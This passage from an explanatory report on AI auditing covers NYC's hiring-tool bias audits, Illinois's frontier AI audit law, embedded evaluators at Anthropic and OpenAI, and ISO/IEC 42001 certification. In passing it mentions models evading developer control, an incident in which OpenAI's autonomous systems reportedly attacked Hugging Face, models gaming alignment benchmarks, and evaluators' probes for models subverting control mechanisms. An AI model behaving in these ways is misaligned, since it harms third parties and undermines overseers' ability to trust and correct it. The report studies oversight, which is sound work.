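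In ISO/IEC's terms, this kind of bias audit is closer to a test, because there is no requirement against which the auditor can judge the result. A completed audit therefore does not show that the tool is fair or lawful. Other discrimination laws still apply, and Local Law 144 expressly preserves candidates' right to sue and the powers of the city's human rights commission.

Some companies have presented their audits as proof that their tools are unbiased. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 bias audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor stated that tools had "passed" various standards, even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which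 that auditor failed a tool.

People often treat 0.8 as an unofficial pass mark. It comes from the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines on hiring, under which enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Group A's ratio of 0.67 would fall below 0.8. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick and colleagues note. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove discrimination.

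A ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out discrimination either. If an employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap of 800 people. With small groups, a ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance. In another of DCWP's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, giving a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

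The four-fifths rule is also about selection rates. An auditor who applies it to scoring rates is judging who scored above the median, and those people may not be the ones who got interviews. Even with a perfect threshold, a bias audit would not fully check the tool, because the required calculations cover so little.

### What the calculation leaves out

The impact ratio does not depend on whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Given enough applicants, a lottery would produce ratios close to 1.00 for every group, even though it would choose the worst candidates as often as the best. Gerchick and colleagues found actual audits based on test data in which a random-number function had generated the applicants' scores, so the ratios could not show how the real tool treats anyone.

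The required categories also leave out age and disability, covering only sex, race and ethnicity. Software that rejected everybody over 55 could have perfect ratios. Wright and colleagues note that the first algorithmic hiring bias case settled with the EEOC, in 2023, involved a system that automatically screened out older applicants. DCWP's calculations are a minimum, so an auditor may add other checks. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also include demographic coverage among the problems that other cities and states should address. They work for Eticas.ai, which built software to help employers comply with the law.

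An auditor may also leave out of the ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided that the summary explains why and still gives the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. In the example with the 17 Native American women, the auditor could have excluded three of the 14 combined groups. There is a good statistical reason to allow this, as one person can change a small group's ratio a lot. But Wright and colleagues found that 20% of the impact ratios in the audits they studied were missing under this rule, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

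Pooling data from several employers can also hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine of them select 30 men and 30 women, while the tenth selects 30 men and only 10 women. The pooled selection rates are 30% for men and 28% for women, which gives a ratio of 0.93. All ten employers could publish that figure, although the tenth's own ratio is 0.33.

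Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in a published audit came from the employer that posted it. They also found that different employers had posted audits with identical results, almost all for tools from the vendor HireVue. They could not always establish why, but one plausible cause is that the audits pooled data from several employers.

Then there are the applicants who don't state their sex or race. Auditors leave them out of the ratios, and 83% of the audits in the study reported some missing information of this kind. The researchers calculated how much difference it could make. If x applicants have no recorded group, a group's selection rate must lie between two extremes:

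- lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + x)
- highest rate = (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

A group's selection rate would be lowest if everyone with missing information belonged to that group and the tool rejected them all, and highest if it selected them all. If the retailer's data had 50 such people, group A's selection rate could range from 40 ÷ 250, or 16%, to 90 ÷ 250, or 36%. Dividing by group B's 30% gives a ratio between 0.53 and 1.20.

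If the applicants with missing demographic data all belonged to one group, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely to hold. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. That figure is probably more realistic, though people who withhold their race may differ from those who state it.

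Finally, an audit covers the past. The rule requires a new audit after a year but not after a change to the tool, so a vendor could replace the model a week after the audit and the published ratios would still be current under the law. Without version numbers, the researchers struggled to tell whether tools had changed between their 2023 and 2024 audits. Some of the 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's.

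### Evidence on compliance and enforcement

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were publishing audits a few months after enforcement began. From 24 October to 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, chosen at random from a list of mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students acted like job seekers, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to point out anything the search had missed.

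| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The data do not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might give its score too little weight for the law to apply, or might have put the audit somewhere hard to find. Employers may also send notices by email or post, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. To comply, one had stopped using its tools for New York jobs.

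The researchers call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the others are breaking the law. This is a serious weakness in a law that relies on complaints, because an applicant who finds no audit does not know whether there is a violation to report.

DCWP also missed potential violations in the bias audits that employers did publish. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the results, reports that DCWP reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same bias audits and identified at least 17 potential cases.

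These 17 problems are only suspected, and one company could have had several, so they do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. But the difference is large enough that DCWP's count is poor evidence of good compliance. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". DCWP agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

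Enforcement may have become stricter in 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, a news report from October, says DCWP's commissioner, Samuel Levine, stressed enforcing existing laws on AI in a speech. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that DCWP has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

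More investigations would at least make ignoring the law riskier. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in June 2025. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. A full year at the maximum rate comes to $547,500, which Wright and colleagues point out can be much less than the cost of a discrimination case.

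### What the published ratios can still show

Despite these gaps, the law has made public some figures that outsiders would otherwise rarely see. The EEOC would typically have to pursue a discrimination complaint to get them. Among the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so employers and vendors have published unfavorable results about their tools. A regulator that sees a ratio of 0.67 can ask the employer for its own data, its cut-off score and evidence that the tool predicts job performance.

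Wright and colleagues had found only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8 in the smaller set of audits available in 2023. That result is a share of ratios and the other is a share of audits, so they conflict less than they seem to. An audit can contain 23 ratios, so low ratios can be rare even when many audits have at least one.

Neither figure describes hiring tools in general, because employers can choose not to publish. In a companion study to *Null Compliance*, several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may see breaking Local Law 144 as less risky than publishing evidence that could support a discrimination case. If so, employers themselves consider the ratios informative, but the published ratios are probably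 better than the unpublished ones.

The law is less useful to applicants than to regulators. Applicants have to find the audit first, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports they read explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant could still notice a low ratio for their own group and ask for a different selection process, though the employer might refuse.

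Some of these problems would be fairly easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. Employers would also have to keep old audits online, because some have replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address. Each audit would give the tool's version number and the dates of the data, so readers could check whether a better ratio came from a changed tool or a different set of applicants.

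## Illinois's audit law and the auditing of frontier AI developers

Illinois will soon require audits that reach a verdict, which New York City's published ratios do not provide. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have managed catastrophic risks as the Act and their own published rules require. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. California and New York State already had safety laws for large developers, but Illinois was the first state to mandate independent audits, according to a law firm's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers.

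### Companies and risks covered

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

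The software company that sells the customer-service agent would not need an audit, however large it grew, because it licenses its language model instead of training one. The model's supplier might need one. But the Act covers only catastrophic risk, which excludes failures such as the agent paying every refund twice. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

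From 1 January 2028, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

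### The annual audit

The first audits are due to begin on the day the framework duty starts, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The company must retain an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

The auditor examines compliance with Section 10 of the Act, a narrower scope than the Act's obligations as a whole, which is how Levi and colleagues describe the audit. Section 10 covers the framework, the reports that developers publish with new models, the summaries of internal risks that they send to the state, and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in Section 15, and whistleblower protections are in Section 20. An auditor could therefore give a developer a clean report on Section 10 without having checked compliance with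 either of those sections, although the framework must cover how the company responds to incidents.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and impose confidentiality. The Act does not expressly mention staff interviews or model tests. An auditor could argue that some interviews or tests are reasonably necessary, but a developer could reply that the Act requires it to provide only "materials".

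Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. It must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

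These rules are stricter than those in the first draft. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 11 May, would have started the audits a year earlier but required only that they be "consistent with best practices". It contained no test of competence and no ban on financial interests. The final Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns large consulting fees from a developer could also audit that developer.

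The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power
- the people who did the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the method, and the nature of the information reviewed
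- the lead auditor's signature "certifying the results of the audit"

A casual reader could mistake the last item for certification of a model. The lead auditor vouches for the findings but does not issue a certificate for the model, and the Act does not create one. The words "substantially" and "material" also leave room for judgement. The May draft would have required the auditor to list every instance of non-compliance it identified, but the auditor can now leave out those it considers minor.

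### A clean report and a safe model

In Illinois, the developer writes many of the criteria it is audited against. The Act requires the developer's framework to describe thresholds but does not set any.

Suppose two developers measure how much their models help novices with a set of laboratory tasks relevant to biological weapons. Developer A's framework commits it to withholding any model that lets novices complete more than 10% of the tasks. Developer B's limit is 50%. Each trains a new model, and novices complete 30% of the tasks with either one. Developer A withholds its model and Developer B releases its own. Both have followed their frameworks, so both can receive a clean audit report, even though Developer B has released a model with the same measured capability as the one Developer A withheld.

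If developer A had released a model that scored 12%, its auditor would have had to consider reporting a deviation, even though the model was less dangerous than the one for which developer B got a clean report. This gives companies a reason to write loose or vague frameworks. The main check on that is publication, because anyone can compare the 10% limit with the 50% one, and a company that raises its limit has to justify the change in public.

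The earlier objection to management-system certificates, that an organisation sets its own objectives, therefore applies to these audits too. A clean report is evidence that the company did what it promised, which the public would otherwise have to take on trust, but it does not establish that any deployed model is safe. The retailer would learn even less from it, because the auditor will not have examined how the agent handles refunds.

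Applying a threshold can also be harder than setting it. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An Illinois auditor in this position would have to decide whether "complying with the framework" means carrying out the promised assessment or reaching the correct conclusion. The Act does not require auditors to repeat a developer's tests, so some will probably check only that the assessment was carried out.

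### Publication, redaction and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it on its website with a high-level summary, and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may first redact material as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow.

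State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may make the same redactions in their version. The May draft would have let the developer withhold from them only what federal law required. The final Act exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. Still, an official deciding whether to sue a developer may start with less information than the auditor had. The Act gives the auditor no express right to tell the public that a redaction hides something important.

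Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act in court. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with just over $500 million in revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's sales, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. A fine of this size would not deter a company that expected to earn much more by releasing a model early, but the published finding might if customers or insurers took it seriously.

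A developer violates the Illinois law simply by failing to follow its own framework, so an auditor's report of a material deviation could lead to a penalty. The Illinois audit therefore has greater consequences than New York City's, where an employer can publish a very poor impact ratio and keep using the tool. The risk of a penalty also gives the developer a strong interest in who the auditor is.

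A developer may eventually be able to comply with the Act by following a federal law or guidance document instead of the state's own requirements. Illinois must have designated that law or document as equivalent, and it must require independent audits at least substantially as strict as the state's.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for company-wide audits, therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

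| Level | Basis and reach of the audit | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides; conclusions mainly about a particular system | The peak of current practice; recommended starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of company-level risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
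| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A developer might claim that it tests every model for hacking skills before its own staff may use it. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the company's test reports for one model and find no problems. At AAL-2, it could also compare the reports with internal training records and ask employees whether anyone had used the model before the tests. At AAL-4, it would have to rule out that the company had trained another model and hidden the records. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably at a company with vast computing power, so the proposal calls for research and trials before anyone offers the top two levels.

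Most outside assessments fell short of even the best examples of the first level. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they relied mostly on public information and publicly available products. Companies that granted deeper access typically did so through one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public, and could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

The proposal favours audits of whole companies because harm can come from how a company handles a model as well as from the model itself. It uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole from an isolated test of one part. For example, a model could refuse every dangerous request in a test, but if the company kept its weights (the numbers that make it work) on a poorly protected server, a thief could steal them and remove the refusals.

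Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that a model may do harm inside the company long before then. Its example is an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so Apollo Research argues that no test of the final version could have caught it.

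These are good reasons to look beyond the model, though some of the people giving them stand to benefit. Staff from the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and all three organisations would have more work if companies adopted its proposals.

The conclusions of a company-wide audit may also become misleading within days or weeks, according to the proposal, which recommends that findings lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true. It would combine periodic reviews of slow-moving matters, such as governance, with extra reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Of these, Illinois's Act requires only the periodic reviews. It also sets no expiry date for audit reports, so a developer could train and release several models between one report and the next.

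### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers let outside assessors work inside their companies before any law required it. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. These details come from *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the announcement. Anthropic compares the arrangement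 to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. This comparison is slightly too favorable, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot dismiss its examiners.

METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

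Those terms are better for readers than the terms of METR's November review of the risk report. For that review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether the company had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Such disclosure is still useful because readers can tell when a conclusion depends on something they cannot see. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

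OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each working within an agreed scope: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. They will look at training, evaluations and use inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a much smaller job, a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

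The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If it uses this right fully, readers will be able to tell whether it found nothing or was unable to look.

Critics objected that this was less than the "employee-like access" for independent evaluators that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees,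 and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing".

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally, and that no standards exist yet for this kind of work. OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

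| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Auditor under the Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Limited to an agreed scope; no internal Slack | All materials "reasonably necessary" |
| Who publishes | METR | The assessors | The developer |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information | Trade secrets, security, public safety and legal duties |
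| Comment on limits | METR may judge the redactions | Apollo Research may explain its limits | No express right for the auditor |

By these terms, METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks like an attempt at AAL-2. The researchers see a great deal of non-public information, can check the company's statements against internal tools and conversations, and can examine practices as well as models. OpenAI's assessors go deeper than an outsider testing a finished product, but each sees only part of the company, so their work has some features of AAL-2 within a narrower scope. The four reports together do not amount to an audit of OpenAI, because nobody is assigned to examine the areas that none of them covers.

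An Illinois audit could fall at either level. An auditor who read the framework, collected the company's records and checked off each commitment would be relying heavily on the company. One who insisted on interviews and raw test results could come closer to AAL-2. The Act requires neither level. However, the auditor must describe its method in the report that the developer publishes, so readers should be able to tell which kind of audit took place unless redactions remove the relevant details.

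None of the three arrangements could rule out deliberate deception. Even METR's team depends on Anthropic for its laptops and accounts, and could miss a project that the company kept on systems those accounts can't reach.

### Who is qualified to audit

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but does not name anyone to judge it. The developer chooses the auditor, and the Act does not require the auditor to be accredited (a later section describes accreditation for bodies that certify management systems). According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has argued that the mandated audits lack a standard methodology, agreed rules of evidence and credentialed auditors.

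In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders are ready for the related task of checking whether companies are adequately managing the risk of losing control of AI. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" puts "the cart before the horse". Companies do not usually make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark only because it learned in training to do well on such benchmarks.

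Much of the Illinois audit is ordinary compliance work, which weakens the trade group's objection. An auditor does not need a mature science of AI control to find out whether a company published its framework, ran the tests it promised and gave its safety staff the authority it described. Financial auditors and security assessors routinely do comparable checks. Developers and auditors also have until 2028 to prepare, and Levi and colleagues suggest that companies consider a trial audit first.

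Cotra's objection is much harder to answer when the auditor has to judge whether a test was any good. Suppose a framework commits a developer to "reliable" tests for deception. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran the tests, but there is no agreed standard for judging whether they were reliable. Credentials would not solve this, because a licensed auditor would still be giving a personal judgement, and the licence might make that judgement look firmer than it was.

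Cotra proposes making the evidence itself public, because people cannot develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Anthropic says some of the information could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, so it shows that information to evaluators and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Details of a model's help with weapons should probably stay private, but a company has much less reason to hide how it chose a threshold or how often a test gave the wrong answer. If auditors published more about thresholds and test errors, other researchers could find mistakes in the auditors' methods before anyone wrote those methods into a standard.

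There are several proposals for deciding who may audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an accreditation programme with tiers and specialities. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US listed companies. This body would be a nonprofit, but government would approve its standards, and it could punish bad auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation.

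In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government planned a slower start, with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework that could later support professional certification. California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state. A public register would help customers find out who an auditor is and perhaps whether anyone has complained about it, but enrolment alone would not show that the auditor can test a model competently.

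There may also be too few auditors for now. Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements name only six evaluating organisations between them, and both name METR. A small organisation that already assesses two competitors could struggle to audit several more developers each year, and it would be hard to replace if it fell out with one of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors lacking some of the necessary expertise could hire subcontractors or form consortia. For example, an accounting firm experienced in examining internal controls could work with a laboratory that knows how to test models. The Illinois Act appears to allow this, because an auditor can meet its competence requirement by contracting with experts.

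### The auditee-pays problem

In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay the auditor. The ban on tying payment to results prevents the most blatant abuse, a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor could still soften its findings in the hope of being hired again the next year. That hope could strongly influence the findings, because a finding of material deviation can expose the developer to a penalty.

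The companies concerned accept that this is a problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic announced it is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it is unlikely to need any one client's fees to stay in business, but a specialist start-up with two or three customers would be more vulnerable to losing one.

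METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens, the credits for running models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs each company's permission to see internal information, and a company that disliked a report could offer less access next time. METR has also tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company involvement, which avoids this dependence. But an outsider working without permission can test only models it can obtain, and cannot examine a company's internal practices.

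*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends several protections that could work even while developers pay:

- mandatory disclosure of financial relationships
- standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor
- cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, in either direction

Illinois has adopted part of the first by requiring the report to disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone involved. The Act contains neither of the others, so an auditor's lead partner could accept a job with the developer the day after signing the report.

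Pooled funding would deal with the problem more directly. Each developer would pay into a fund, and someone else would choose the auditors. The Act already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering it, so Illinois would have a model for collecting the money. It would still need to decide who picks the auditors and how to keep that person independent of the industry and politics. A state official who chose badly could assign the same incompetent auditor to every developer, whereas a bad choice under the present system affects one company.

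### Audits as a shield against lawsuits

Another objection is that an audit could protect a company more than the public. An early 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This would have given companies a good reason to volunteer for scrutiny. But if the certifier had missed a fault, an injured person might have lost a case they would otherwise have won. Certifiers competing for customers would also have had a reason to set looser standards. The state could have withdrawn a lax certifier's designation, but it would probably have had to discover the problem first.

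The Illinois Act does not offer this bargain. Its duties add to those under other laws, and it does not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. It also creates no new right to sue, so a person harmed by a model would have to rely on other law. The developer could offer a clean audit report as evidence that it had been careful, and the injured person could answer that the auditor had checked the developer against a framework the developer wrote itself.

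*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a different kind of legal protection, "safe harbours" for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. Without some protection, a small auditor might avoid publishing a damaging finding for fear of an expensive lawsuit. The condition matters because an auditor with too much protection would have little to lose by signing a careless report. The condition will be difficult to apply until auditors agree on what the best practices are.

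## UiPath's two certificates: one for the management system, one for the agents

An auditor under the Illinois Act will write a report but will not issue a certificate. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, holds two AI certificates. UiPath (2025) announced on 27 October that its AI management system had met ISO/IEC 42001. In March 2026, it announced a certificate under AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. Schellman, an American firm that specialises in cybersecurity audits, did both audits.

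Both certificates involve the same company and the same auditor, so they differ mostly in what was certified. One covers how UiPath manages its work on AI, and the other covers software it sells. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification*, a post by its chief information security officer, draws this distinction clearly, but it also claims that the two certificates together "create complete confidence", which goes well beyond what either can support.

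### The management-system certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023, and any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it, according to BDO's *Third Party Attestation*, an accounting firm's presentation. Most of its requirements concern how the organisation works. For example, the organisation must:

- define the scope of its management system
- assess the risks of its AI systems, including possible consequences for individuals and society
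- audit itself at planned intervals, and correct the causes of any problems it finds

Suppose the vendor of the customer-service agent applies for this certificate. It lists wrong refunds as a risk, decides to test every new version before release, and allows at most 10% of refund decisions to be wrong. If the vendor released version 4.1 without the test, the auditor should report a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement). If the vendor tested every version and each got 9% of refund decisions wrong, the auditor would probably have nothing to report, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a maximum error rate and the vendor stayed within its own limit.

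The auditor may read the vendor's test results, but mainly to check that the vendor ran the tests and acted on what they showed, so the certificate doesn't give a buyer an error rate for any particular agent.

A certification body carries out the first audit in two stages. In stage 1, its auditors read the organisation's documents and decide whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and examine records to see whether the organisation does what its documents describe. The study guide *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026) names the statement of applicability as the main document for stage 2. This statement lists the controls the organisation has chosen and gives its reasons for including or excluding controls. After stage 2, people who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate.

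The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal. UiPath was certified by September 2025, according to its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 ushers in a new era of trusted agentic automation*, so its certificate should run until about September 2028. Surveillance auditors repeat only part of the audit. According to the study guide, they always check how the organisation evaluates and corrects its own work, and they pay special attention to AI systems added since stage 2. But UiPath could release a new agent the week after a visit, and almost a year could pass before an outsider looked at how the company had managed it.

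UiPath's audit also came early in the life of its main agent product. The company released its agent platform publicly in April 2025 and had started certification by May, so Schellman can have seen at most about five months of records from public use. The next surveillance audits should be more informative, because UiPath will have dealt with more complaints, failures and updates by then.

UiPath adds that the audit covered "the entire UiPath AIMS scope", where AIMS stands for AI management system. An organisation defines the scope of its own management system, so the entire scope could be the whole company or a single department. Only the scope statement on the certificate shows which.

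An older example is Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024), which expired in June 2025. It certifies that UiPath runs a management system that meets ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, for a stated scope. Such a statement doesn't have to name a product. Schellman also expressly disclaims any warranty of fitness for a particular purpose.

### Who checks the certification body

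ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates or license the companies that do. Any firm could therefore offer ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and accreditation is meant to give buyers a way to tell competent firms from careless ones.

The US-based ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) has accredited Schellman to certify organizations to ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB's British counterpart, UKAS, accredits such certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1. An accreditation body examines the certifier's procedures and staff records and watches some of its auditors at work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a certifier from selling advice on management systems, because it might later have to audit its own advice.

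ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to management systems of every kind, from food safety to information security. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It covers topics such as auditors' technical competence and conflicts of interest, and includes a certificate template. Annexes on audit time, with worked examples, take up 14 of the 31 pages listed in its contents. Audit time matters because a certifier that charges a fixed fee earns more per day if its auditors leave early.

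UiPath began its certification two months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so a buyer cannot assume that Schellman followed the new requirements in the first audit. The buyer can ask whether the surveillance audits follow them.

Accreditation makes it much more likely that a competent auditor carried out a proper audit (a later section covers certificates that allegedly lacked one), but it does not change what the certificate covers. ANAB checks Schellman, and Schellman checks UiPath's management system, but neither has to find out how often an agent makes mistakes.

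### What AIUC-1 requires
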